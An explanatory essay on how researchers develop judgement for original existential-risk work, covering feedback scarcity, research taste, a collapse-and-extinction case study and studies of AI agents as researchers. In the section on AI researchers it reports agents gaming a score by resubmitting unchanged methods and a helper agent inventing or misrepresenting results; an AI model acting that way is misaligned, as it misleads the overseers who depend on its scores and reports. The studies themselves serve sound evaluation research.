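# Developing the capacity for original research on existential risk

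## What is original research on existential risk, and why is it hard to learn?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The wording goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), who defined it in *Existential Risks* as a risk whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorted the possible outcomes into extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, and a lasting dystopia, in which civilisation continues in a form with little or no value.

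A disaster can be very large without being an existential risk. Bostrom left out a world war fought with conventional weapons, and even a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, because humanity could recover from either. He also judged risks by what people know at the time. He counted the first atomic test because some people then feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have.

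Systematic research on existential risk began around the start of this century. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, trace the field to a group of transhumanists (people who hope to extend human capacities through technology) who feared that uncontrolled advances in artificial intelligence could end humanity and their hopes for it. The effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good, later brought in money and researchers. Other researchers came from outside these groups and for different reasons.

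Original research here means work in which the researcher chooses or frames the question and reaches an answer that was not already available. It differs from carrying out someone else's plan, for example by running a specified simulation, coding interviews, or reproducing an experiment. The field depends on that kind of work, which may demand great technical skill, but a person can do it well for years without having to decide what is worth finding out.

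### The main kinds of work

Some researchers estimate hazards, such as nuclear winter. The hypothesis is that burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), the notice for a talk by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, lists the many parts of the estimate: the likely targets, the fuel there, whether it catches fire, the amount and composition of the smoke, how high the smoke rises, how much of it the rain washes out, how the climate responds, and how crops respond to the climate.

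A recent study starts halfway along that chain. Piacente (2026) reports in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar* that Ananth Ranjithkumar and colleagues modelled a regional nuclear war on the border between Ukraine and Russia. They assumed the war put five million tonnes of black carbon into the stratosphere, an amount other studies of limited nuclear war also use, so that the results can be compared. In the model, the northern hemisphere cooled by about 1 °C on average in the first year, with falls of up to 5 °C in Russia and 4 °C in the United States, and the disturbance lasted about six years.

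The example also shows that original research begins with choosing a question. A student who runs that model with the standard five million tonnes of soot is carrying out a plan. The student would be choosing a question by doubting that figure and finding a way to check whether such a war would loft that much soot, or by asking what would turn several years of bad harvests, which humanity could endure by Bostrom's definition, into a collapse that it could not.

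Engineered pandemics are harder to estimate in this way because the risk depends so much on what people will choose to build and release. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) relies on human judgement instead, taking its estimates of future biological catastrophe from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 exercise in which subject experts and "superforecasters" (generalists with a proven record on short-range questions) debated long-run dangers and assigned probabilities to them. The paper treats these forecasts as the best available source but concedes that the two groups disagreed substantially. Much of the researcher's work is therefore deciding whose forecasts to use.

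Conceptual research proceeds mainly by argument, definition and modelling, because the decisive data do not exist. Even the field's central term, "existential catastrophe", needs this kind of work. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks whether an event counts as one because of what in fact follows from it or because of how the prospects looked at the time, and whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value. The choice between potential and expected value matters if, for example, a disaster leaves humanity one chance in a million of a full recovery. In a strict sense the potential survives, but nearly all of the expected value is gone.

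Strategic work is closely related to this, and involves working out what is coming and which problems deserve attention first. *Research skills*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of Ajeya Cotra, who built a framework for estimating when people might develop transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution.

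Empirical AI safety researchers run experiments on AI systems to learn how dangerous behaviour arises and how to detect or prevent it. The same guide describes a mathematics graduate, Neel, who joined the AI company DeepMind to work on mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in this area try to work out what computations a trained network performs internally. They guess what a component does, alter or remove it, and check whether the network's behaviour changes as they predicted. Neel hopes such methods could one day expose a dangerous system before it does harm.

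Governance researchers study which rules, institutions and negotiations would lower a risk. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, for example, has developed the Stepping Stones Approach to nuclear disarmament, a process for drawing nuclear-armed states back into cooperative talks. Because this work aims to get governments to act, researchers need to understand diplomats at least as well as they understand the weapons.

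People move between these kinds of work, and one project may need several of them. All of them fit awkwardly with academic standards. 80,000 Hours observes that universities reward work on questions that a discipline's methods can settle decisively, whereas the most important questions can rarely be answered rigorously. The researcher must gather many weak pieces of evidence and reach a reasonable overall judgement. This is a kind of skill, but it is not obvious how to practise it.

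### Why experience teaches so slowly

People learn most crafts through a feedback loop, in which they make a judgement and then find out whether it was right. An apprentice joiner cuts a joint, finds that it does not fit, and cuts the next one differently. The apprentice can learn this way because the loop is short and a poor fit has only a few possible causes.

Bostrom argued that nobody can approach existential risks by trial and error, because there is no opportunity to learn from the error. There is also little record to study. For some hazards, such as asteroid strikes, smaller events of the same type help researchers estimate the chance of a large one, but Bostrom found no precedent for most of the serious risks.

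Suppose one researcher puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 per cent and another puts it at 10 per cent. If the century passes safely, the first will have given a probability of 0.99 to what happened and the second 0.90, so the evidence will favour the first by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. Although their estimates differed tenfold, a hundred years of waiting will have produced little evidence about whose was better. If humanity instead goes extinct, nobody will be left to check either estimate. Bostrom made the same point when he said that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since the winner could never collect.

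Looking for earlier signs of a catastrophe helps less than it might seem, for reasons Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Questions that resolve soon and cleanly tend to have an uncertain connection to the catastrophe, and those with a clear connection may take decades to resolve. Researchers can watch a cluster of early indicators, but choosing them relies on the same judgement that needs testing. For example, one analyst takes the absence of nuclear war since 1945 as proof that deterrence is stable, another takes it as a run of luck, and the record alone does not show which of them should revise their view.

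The 2022 tournament gives the best available data on whether early signs help. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the answers with the 169 participants' predictions. Some questions gave clear feedback. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and subject experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups could learn from this that they had underestimated the pace of AI.

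The forecasters could not learn whether their views on extinction were any good. The institute found correlations close to zero between their short-run accuracy and their beliefs about the long-term risks, none of them statistically significant. The more accurate forecasters did not lean towards either alarm or calm.

This was a weak test. Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumes no change. The test therefore did little to distinguish skill from luck, and it could easily have missed a real link between short-run and long-run judgement. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030, so learners face a long wait for feedback.

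Existential risk research has fewer settled methods than chemistry for correcting a newcomer's work when outcomes are missing. A chemistry student may never see her compound used, but her supervisor can tell her that she has contaminated the sample. In Beard and Hobson's anthology, SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox survey the methods researchers use to quantify existential hazards and find none of them perfect. They ask their colleagues to use several methods and to apply them more openly and rigorously. In another chapter, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp attack the field's original approach as elitist and methodologically limited. In a third, Adrian Currie worries that scientific incentives push researchers towards safe hypotheses when the subject calls for a wide search. Established researchers may therefore give a newcomer different advice on how to do the work well.

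The difficulty remains even where the underlying science is well established. Climate physics is a mature discipline, yet *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that scientists are still divided over the answer. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025), a consensus study requested by the US Congress, concludes that uncertainties compound along the whole causal chain and, together with a lack of data and validated models, limit how precisely anyone can state the consequences of a given war. The committee recommends that US agencies support projects to compare the competing models. Such comparisons would give modellers some feedback by showing where their results differ from others', but would not reveal a mistake that all the models share.

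### How the difficulty varies

Some areas of existential risk research give clearer and faster feedback than others. An interpretability researcher may learn within days that her guess about a component was wrong, because she removes it and the network behaves exactly as before. Over a year she can discover dozens of such mistakes and learn from them. A governance researcher waits longer, perhaps years, to see whether officials take up a proposal. Even then, he usually can't tell whether it prevented anything, since a war that diplomacy averted looks the same afterwards as a war that was never going to happen. Someone who estimates the probability of extinction may go through a whole career without finding out clearly whether the estimate was right.

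The interpretability researcher quickly finds out whether she was right about one network, but not whether her method would work on a much more capable system, or whether the danger she has in mind is the one that matters. A researcher who chooses questions because they offer plenty of feedback can thus become very good at answering ones that have little to do with existential risk, while one who insists on the large questions may never discover a bad habit of thought. Karger and colleagues propose to reduce this problem by scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgements, which gives a result in days.

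When feedback is scarce, researchers have to rely heavily on what they call research taste, the judgement that guides which question to take up, which approach to try, which anomaly to pursue and when to stop. The physicist William Shockley, whom 80,000 Hours cites, listed similar abilities among those behind a productive researcher, such as thinking of a good question and recognising a worthwhile result. Laboratory scientists eventually notice when they have chosen questions badly, because the results are dull or never come. A conceptual researcher with poor taste can keep working without noticing the problem, because colleagues may still enjoy the essays.

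It also makes it hard to know when to think for oneself. An inside view is a person's own model of a question, built from the reasons rather than from trust in others' conclusions. (Psychologists who study forecasting use the phrase more narrowly, for a prediction based on the details of a case rather than the record of similar cases.) Deference means adopting a conclusion because someone judged more reliable holds it. For example, two people may both believe that nuclear winter would be severe. One defers to climate scientists she respects, while the other has an inside view and can explain that the answer depends heavily on how much soot rises above the rain clouds, and what observation would change his mind.

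Everyone defers on most questions, and a newcomer who refused to would make little progress. But original research requires an inside view on at least some questions, because someone who knows only the conclusions cannot see which steps behind them are weak. To defer, a researcher also needs a reason to think one person more reliable than another, which in most fields comes from track records. On existential risk, superforecasters and experts disagree about the risks, and their scores on short-run questions have so far given little help in choosing between them. Karger and colleagues list how to balance deference and scepticism among the unsolved problems of their own forecasting programme.

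Anyone who wants more people to do this work well therefore faces three questions. What does the ability consist of, and can anyone recognise it before events show whether the research was right? Can people train it, given that deliberate practice (repeated work on a defined weakness) depends on prompt, informative feedback, which the field often lacks? And how much do mentors, reading groups and fellowships (paid research programmes for newcomers) add to what participants would have learned without them? Most training programmes, and most of the data about them, concern AI. Part of the answer has to come from studies of science, forecasting and expertise in other fields, where people more often find out whether they were right.

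## Which subskills does the ability consist of?

Machine-learning researchers who reflect on what newcomers lack tend to name research taste, suspicion of one's own results, and communication. Coding and mathematics are not on the list because a bright newcomer either has these skills already or can tell what to study. The list is based on practitioners' impressions, not measurement.

Taste matters because research is a search through more hypotheses, experiments and arguments than anyone has time to try. Suppose a proof takes four steps, and at each step a mathematician must pick the right move from several. Someone who picks correctly 80 per cent of the time will complete the proof on 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 per cent, of attempts. Someone who picks correctly 60 per cent of the time will complete it on only 13 per cent. The first mathematician is about three times as likely to succeed,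 and over ten steps would be nearly eighteen times as likely. This calculation assumes that one wrong move ruins the attempt. Real researchers can go back, so it also helps to notice a dead end early.

Suspicion is the habit of asking what else could have produced a result. For example, an interpretability researcher might remove a component from a network and see the behaviour change as she predicted. Before concluding that she has found what the component does, she should remove a few others at random, because the network might respond the same way to any damage of that size. Many newcomers pick up this habit after one harsh round of peer review, but even experienced people look less hard for flaws in a conclusion they like.

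Communication is part of the ability because a finding about existential risk usually lowers the risk only if someone else acts on it. Most researchers will never run the laboratory or negotiate the treaty that their work concerns.

The effects of these abilities multiply, which may explain why a few researchers are so much more productive than the rest. In a hypothetical group of 32 researchers, each person is either ordinary (scored 1) or good (scored 2) at each of five abilities: having ideas, choosing among them, testing them quickly, reading the results correctly and explaining them. Every combination of scores occurs once. If output were the sum of a person's scores, the best six people would produce 23 per cent of the total. If it were the product, they would produce 46 per cent, and the person who is good at everything would produce 32 times as much as the person who is ordinary at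 everything.

With more abilities and finer grades, the distribution of output approaches a log-normal, in which most people cluster at the low end and a few produce far more. (The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve.) An uneven record of discoveries would fit this model, but it could also arise because luck and funding favour a few people. If the model is right, learners gain most by working on whatever they do worst. Raising an ability from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the product by half, whereas raising one from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it by an eighth.

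### The parts of taste

Taste is the vaguest item on the list because it covers so many choices, including which of ten findings deserves the reader's attention. One way to clarify it is to split it into intuition, a conceptual framework, a strategic picture and conviction.

For example, a researcher who studies nuclear winter might question the standard figure of five million tonnes of soot. Intuition is her quick sense that the figure deserves a second look. Her conceptual framework is what she knows about how fires and the atmosphere work, and she uses it to explain why the figure is open to question. Soot lasts for years only if it rises above the rain clouds, so the answer depends on how the fires burn. Her strategic picture helps her judge that the question is worth months of work, because several studies use the same figure and would share any mistake in it. Conviction keeps her going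 when the first data on city fires are messy.

Unlike the other subskills, conviction depends more on temperament than on knowledge. People usually become confident in their ideas well before their ideas become reliable. A researcher needs enough conviction to keep a good idea after one bad result, but not so much that they defend a poor idea for years.

The subskills also develop at different speeds. Intuition improves faster for single experiments than for whole projects, where feedback is slow or never comes. An explicit framework has an advantage over intuition in those projects because colleagues can inspect its steps even when nobody can check the conclusion. They can't inspect the reasoning of a conceptual researcher who says only that an argument "feels wrong."

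### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

Another approach sorts people by their strengths. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts in AI safety on behalf of MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors. They described three types of researcher.

Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments and decide what to work on from their own model of the problem. Iterators are strong experimenters who run a test, learn from it and quickly run the next. Amplifiers know enough to do research, but contribute most by managing people and projects and by explaining the work. Connectors' taste rests mainly on the framework and the strategic picture, and Iterators' on intuition trained by many experiments. The other lists describe a single researcher and hardly mention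 the Amplifier's skill of making other researchers more productive.

The interviewees mostly wanted Iterators. Safety teams at the large AI companies had a backlog of experiments and needed people to run them. Organisations with fewer than ten staff had usually formed around one Connector's vision and saw little need for another. Those with ten to thirty staff needed Amplifiers most. Academics valued Connectors more than the companies did. One interviewee complained that the field already had plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good.

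This shows what existing organisations wanted to hire, not what the field needed. One reader objected that asking organisations how many Connectors they want is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. An organisation built on one research agenda has little use for someone who thinks the agenda is mistaken, even if that person is right. Employers may also prefer Iterators partly because good ones are easier to identify. According to yams and colleagues, employers can identify a good Iterator from papers, code and timed programming tests, whereas most interviewees thought identifying a good Connector took extended conversations with several experts.

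Several interviewees at growing organisations also said that people with vision and taste tended to be worse at compromise. That may be true, but hiring can create the same impression. Candidates who lack vision and taste and are also bad at compromise rarely reach an interview, so among those who do, the two strengths will seem opposed even if they are unrelated in the wider population.

### Skills for questions without decisive data

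All of these lists come from people who work largely on AI, where experiments are often possible. Other questions about existential risk require skills that experimenters can do without. In *The Wicked Problem Experience*, Holden Karnofsky describes "wicked problems", which are so vaguely defined that he has no clear goal and no way to tell when he has reached it. His examples include whether civilisation is declining and whether AI could make this the most important century for humanity. Someone who tries to answer such a question without relying on experts could spend a lifetime reading about it.

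The researcher therefore has to decide what would count as an answer, and when to stop. Karnofsky's *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems* recommends laziness, impatience, hubris and self-preservation. Laziness and impatience might help because a student who tries to read everything before forming a view on a wicked problem will never form one. Hubris lets a person take a position on a subject that others have studied for longer. Self-preservation matters because the work wears people down. Karnofsky says that he constantly has to revise his goals, and calls the experience "a bit of a mental health gauntlet". On his blog, Cold Takes, he says that he organises his learning around writing, and reads only in order to write. This helps him limit his reading, since he can see from a draft which facts the argument needs.

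Wicked problems also require the ability to turn a vague question into one that somebody can work on. Rethink Priorities' *Worldview Investigations Team*, a group that advises on how to spend charitable money, describes its work as making philosophical and strategic problems "manageable" and "modelable". The manageable version may leave out whatever made the original question important, so a good researcher keeps track of both versions and says how far an answer to the manageable one also answers the original.

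At the end the researcher must commit to an overall judgement, however tentative, which is uncomfortable when the evidence isn't conclusive. People who want to reduce the risk from AI disagree about when powerful systems will arrive, how hard it will be to make them safe and what success would look like. A report that only lists the considerations on each side leaves them with the same disagreements.

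Breadth matters too. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) advises newcomers to combine one or a few strong specialities with the ability to talk to people in other fields. It considers the gap between engineering and natural science on one side and policy, social science and the humanities on the other the hardest and most important to bridge. Its example is John Kelmelis, a geographer and remote sensing expert who went to work at the US State Department. His colleagues kept asking him about unrelated sciences, and when he protested that he lacked the expertise, they told him that he was a scientist and should figure it out.

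The institute also tells graduate students to choose a large topic and then a small question within it. Someone interested in military AI, for example, might study how autonomous underwater drones affect anti-submarine warfare. The student can finish a project on the small question, and learns something about the large topic by doing it.

Governance researchers need to know how institutions work from the inside. The 2024 interviews yielded too little data on governance organisations to include them, but MATS covered some in a second round of interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025. The interviewees said that many technically strong candidates did not know which government agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials actually make policy. Reading fills only part of this gap, because people need to work in government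 to learn when to raise an issue, whom to approach first and how to work with opponents. The interviewees also valued the ability to accept a partial win, which few lists of research skills mention. MATS spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work, and the details may not apply in other countries because the examples are American.

### One study, skill by skill

Luisa Rodriguez used nearly all of these skills in her study of whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to human extinction, and her write-up is detailed enough to show where she used each one.

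Researchers needed a strategic picture to see that it was still an open question whether the survivors of a nuclear war would die out. Climate models can estimate how far harvests would fall after such a war, but they can't answer that question. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out that no university has a department for the subject, and that governments have little incentive to plan for a time when their countries may no longer exist. The answer matters because, if collapse usually led to extinction, a disaster that killed nine people in ten would be almost as bad for humanity's future as one that killed everybody.

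Rodriguez then narrowed the question to make it manageable. She defined collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power, water and effective government, at the same time and for more than six months. She asked only whether extinction would follow fairly directly, within about a generation. She set aside how likely such disasters are and whether humanity might survive but stagnate forever or end up in a lasting dystopia. Finally, she replaced the general idea of a catastrophe with three cases.

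Rodriguez judged extinction "exceedingly unlikely" in the mildest case, in which half the world's population dies but roads, power lines and the climate are unharmed. In the second case, 90 per cent of people die, leaving 800 million survivors, infrastructure suffers major damage and something like a nuclear winter sets in. She still thought extinction very unlikely. In the worst case, 99.99 per cent die, leaving 800,000 survivors, and she called extinction "fairly unlikely". She thought extinction would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

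These judgements depend on the fact that humanity dies out only if every surviving group does. Rodriguez estimated that between 100 and 1,000 people could be enough to repopulate the planet. If there are *n* groups, and each dies out with probability *p* independently of the others, then all of them die out with probability *p* to the power of *n*. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance that all of them do is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it is 45 per cent. But Rodriguez argued that to accept the 99 per cent figure for groups of that size, you would have to think there was a 99 per cent chance that practically nobody among 100,000 people would manage to feed themselves and have children.

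Suspicion is needed here because the calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the groups survive or die out independently. If there were a 5 per cent chance of something that would kill every group at once, such as a disease that reached them all, the chance of extinction with 800 groups would be slightly over 5 per cent instead of 1 in 3,000, and adding more groups could not bring it below 5 per cent. Rodriguez warned that the calculation underestimates the risk if the groups' fates are linked. She also gave reasons to think the links would be weak, chiefly that no disaster would strike every region equally. But she acknowledged that she might be wrong, because later shocks could be more frequent or severe than she assumed, and groups might avoid one another for fear of infection until each was too small to last.

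A reader should also be suspicious. Rodriguez describes her estimates as an upper bound because a population that falls below the minimum viable size can still recover. She notes that some ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. The possibility of recovery is a good reason to think the estimates are too high, but linked fates are a reason to think they are too low, so her argument doesn't establish that they are an upper bound.

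Much of the remaining work consisted of weighing imperfect evidence. Humans lived without modern systems for many thousands of years, which suggests that survivors could do so again. But more than 100 well-supplied explorers on the Franklin expedition died after being stranded in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting techniques of the Inuit, who lived well there. Rodriguez replied that between one and two billion people are probably subsistence farmers, who already know how to grow food. She estimated that even if half the world died, more than 50 million people would very likely have the skills and resources to feed themselves.

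She also had to decide when to defer to experts. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation and was one of her two supervisors, is among those who think that civilisation would probably collapse if half the population or even fewer people died. Rodriguez disagreed because four billion people would remain, and she found it hard to imagine that they could not keep critical systems running somewhere. Most of the experts she consulted also thought a worldwide collapse very unlikely in that case. She took the experts' opinions seriously but relied on her own reasoning, and because she stated it, a reader who sides with Dartnell can see which step to dispute.

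Her way of communicating makes that easier. She states that she spent five to ten hours on one important part, about whether people could survive without modern food, water and power, and that she relied on popular books, newspaper opinion pieces and interviews with experts. Few academic papers disclose this. Readers can use it to judge how much to trust that part, and other researchers can see where a month of work might change the answer.

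The scope is less clear, because Rodriguez sets aside further disasters after the collapse but discusses violent conflict among the survivors. Readers may wonder whether her conclusions assume that no major war follows. Someone repeating the result could also easily drop the words "fairly directly", which would make the claim much stronger than hers.

The study made little use of institutional knowledge, but anyone who wanted a government to act on its findings, for example by storing food where survivors could reach it, would need a lot of that knowledge.

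### Which subskills is AI taking over?

Two papers from the summer of 2026 tested Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.8 as a researcher, and their results at first look contradictory.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model no longer resemble the data it was built for. For each question, an AI agent (a model that can use a computer and work through many steps on its own) had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and access to the web. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference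 submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They also began with good ideas, which the graders found similar to their own early approaches. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The failures were mostly failures of taste. The agent working on personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but settled on one after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches, ruled each out within 14 hours on weak evidence, and then argued that no solution of that kind could exist. Its grader called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Neither agent started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

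The results on suspicion were more mixed. The agents gave up attractive claims when the data went against them. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misrepresented results, but the agent in charge caught each one before the final draft. AI reviewers also spotted many of the faults that the human graders later raised. But the reviewers did not separate the fatal faults from the trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats to the papers instead of redesigning the experiments. The agents also wrote badly, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

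Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team publicly doubt that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one experiment with a rival model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw most of the same failures, but they could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited that model's abilities in this kind of research.

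Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave the same model a different kind of task. They chose ten AI faults that existing tests can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each fault, five agents in parallel proposed ways to retrain a small model, tested them, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents reduced all ten faults, and for each one their leading method also beat the small model without retraining on a test the agents had never seen.

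Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who had on average two and a half years' experience in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts while the humans submitted their ideas without testing them. For three of the faults, no human proposal both improved safety and preserved the model's general abilities, which is perhaps to be expected of untested methods. Two of the three authors also have ties to Anthropic, whose model they were testing.

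In another comparison, they started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets did about equally well. Choosing an approach, which people usually count as part of taste, therefore no longer seems to need a human when there is a score to improve.

AI is taking over the parts of research that have a short feedback loop, including some that require judgement. Opus 4.8 had reasonable ideas in both studies, but in one it learned within about an hour whether an idea had worked, while in the other it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. Chen and colleagues still had to choose the faults, check that the tests measured them, keep one test hidden and watch for cheating. They caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance.

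Much of existential risk research has no such score. Neither paper tested work on nuclear war or pandemics, or a conceptual study like Rodriguez's. An agent could probably have gathered her sources and done her arithmetic, but it was harder to decide whether the survivors' fates were independent enough for the arithmetic to mean anything. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that errors in judgments like this are a danger even if the AI systems are not trying to deceive anyone. On vague tasks that people find hard to check, automated research could look convincing and still contain a critical mistake that neither humans nor agents notice. If they are right, the more of the work AI does, the more suspicious people will need to be of arguments they did not develop themselves.

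Employers expect something similar. In interviews at the end of 2025, technical organisations still mainly wanted Iterators, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes on more of the daily experimental work. The organisations called research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. MATS describes its findings as impressions and has not formally checked how well its 2024 report held up, so there is no track record yet for judging these forecasts.

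The interviewees had already seen in their own teams that senior engineers get more out of AI tools than juniors do, because seniors recognise badly designed code and send it back, whereas juniors often accept it. Organisations therefore expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. But many Iterators developed their taste by running many experiments for other people, and newcomers may soon have fewer chances to learn that way.

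## Can good research judgement be recognised?

A newcomer who has fewer chances to develop taste by running other people's experiments could practise it directly by writing ten research proposals, picking the best, and asking an experienced researcher whether she picked well. This exercise helps only if the researcher's answer depends on which proposal is best. If the answers are close to random, she will learn nothing, and if they follow a local fashion, she will learn that fashion instead of good judgement. So it makes sense to ask whether anyone can recognise research judgement before asking whether people can train it.

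Testing research judgement by carrying out every proposal would cost too much, and in existential risk research even the finished work may not show which proposals were worthwhile. Researchers have therefore studied whether experienced people agree with one another, and whether people who predict some things well can be trusted on others.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

In *TASTE*, a study published by Anthropic in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton set out to test whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. To build the test, they first had to find out how far human researchers agree.

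The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. For each one, the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have prompted it, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. The team threw out the weak questions, added some of their own and kept 45. The model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and AI graders, with some human review, cut these to three per question, or 135 in total. The graders favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones, because the team had found that resemblance was a rough sign of quality.

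Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals on a scale from 1 (typical AI output) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). They also marked their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Four raters scored the proposals for each question, first alone, with 90 minutes for five questions, or about six minutes per proposal. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements for an hour per five questions, and revised their scores.

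To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues took each case in which a researcher had scored one proposal above another and checked whether the two people in the other pair had ranked the two proposals the same way. They left out ties, so people scoring at random would agree half the time. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53 per cent of the time, so knowing which of two proposals one experienced researcher preferred was almost no help in predicting another's preference.

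Researchers' ratings matched other people's 68 per cent of the time when they were given after discussion and with strong confidence. Both conditions mattered, since the match was only 59 per cent for confident ratings given before discussion and 49 per cent for all ratings given after it. The 68 per cent figure comes from just 58 comparisons, so luck could have moved it by about ten points in either direction.

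Still, the discussions were probably useful. Partners simply persuading each other would not have raised the agreement figure, because it compares people who had not discussed the proposals together. Averaging out two people's errors does not explain the gain either, since agreement was 57 per cent when the team averaged the partners' original scores instead. Perhaps discussion helps people find out which of their opinions they can defend.

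The team recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. One researcher had misread the proposal in 17 per cent of them, one did not know about earlier work in 9 per cent, and both found the text confusing in 6 per cent. More time and clearer writing would probably remove most of these disagreements. But in 23 per cent the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, and in 21 per cent they weighed importance, novelty and ease of completion differently. Most of the rest had miscellaneous causes.

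In one discussion of research proposals, two researchers disagreed about a plan to check whether jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training) leave detectable traces. One liked it because it was a simple first step, while her partner thought it was unoriginal. They understood each other's reasons and still ranked the proposals differently. A newcomer who heard both reactions would learn something about the two researchers but still wouldn't know whether to pursue the plan.

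### What the filtering does

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. The two proposals could be written for different questions. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92. Other researchers agreed with the chosen answer an estimated 77 per cent of the time, based on the 85 pairs where their scores were not tied.

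For many of the pairs, nobody outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so the team drew a score for each proposal separately, often from different people, and compared the two. Baig and colleagues found 83 per cent agreement when they counted only pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, but this covers just 50 of the 92 pairs. Without the four most frequent proposals, agreement falls to about 70 per cent. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers, and three supplied 79.

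Researchers agreed about three-quarters of the time on pairs of proposals where one of them was sure and saw a wide gap, so the figure doesn't apply to proposals in general. Someone could make doctors look similarly consistent by keeping only the X-rays on which one doctor felt certain. The filters make sense for testing AI models, which needs cases with a fairly clear answer, but a newcomer often has to choose between two proposals that both seem reasonable. The team also used the same ratings to check that the filters raised agreement, so agreement might be lower in a fresh set of ratings.

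The unfiltered 53 per cent may be too pessimistic, though, because the proposals were so alike. One AI model wrote them all, AI graders had already removed many of the weaker ones, and the human raters gave nearly three-quarters of them a 2 or a 3. People who can't agree on how to rank similar proposals may still agree that a good one is better than a hopeless one. Fellowships that choose applicants partly by their research ideas face the same difficulty near the cut-off, where the candidates are most alike.

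### Agreement and correctness

Even perfect agreement would not show that the researchers were right. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and two researchers each pick it independently with probability *p*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is 68 per cent of the time if *p* is 0.8, and 53 per cent if *p* is 0.62.

Even researchers who barely agree might have some skill. If five of them each had a 62 per cent chance of being right, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 72 per cent of the time, so a newcomer could get a better answer by asking several people than by asking one.

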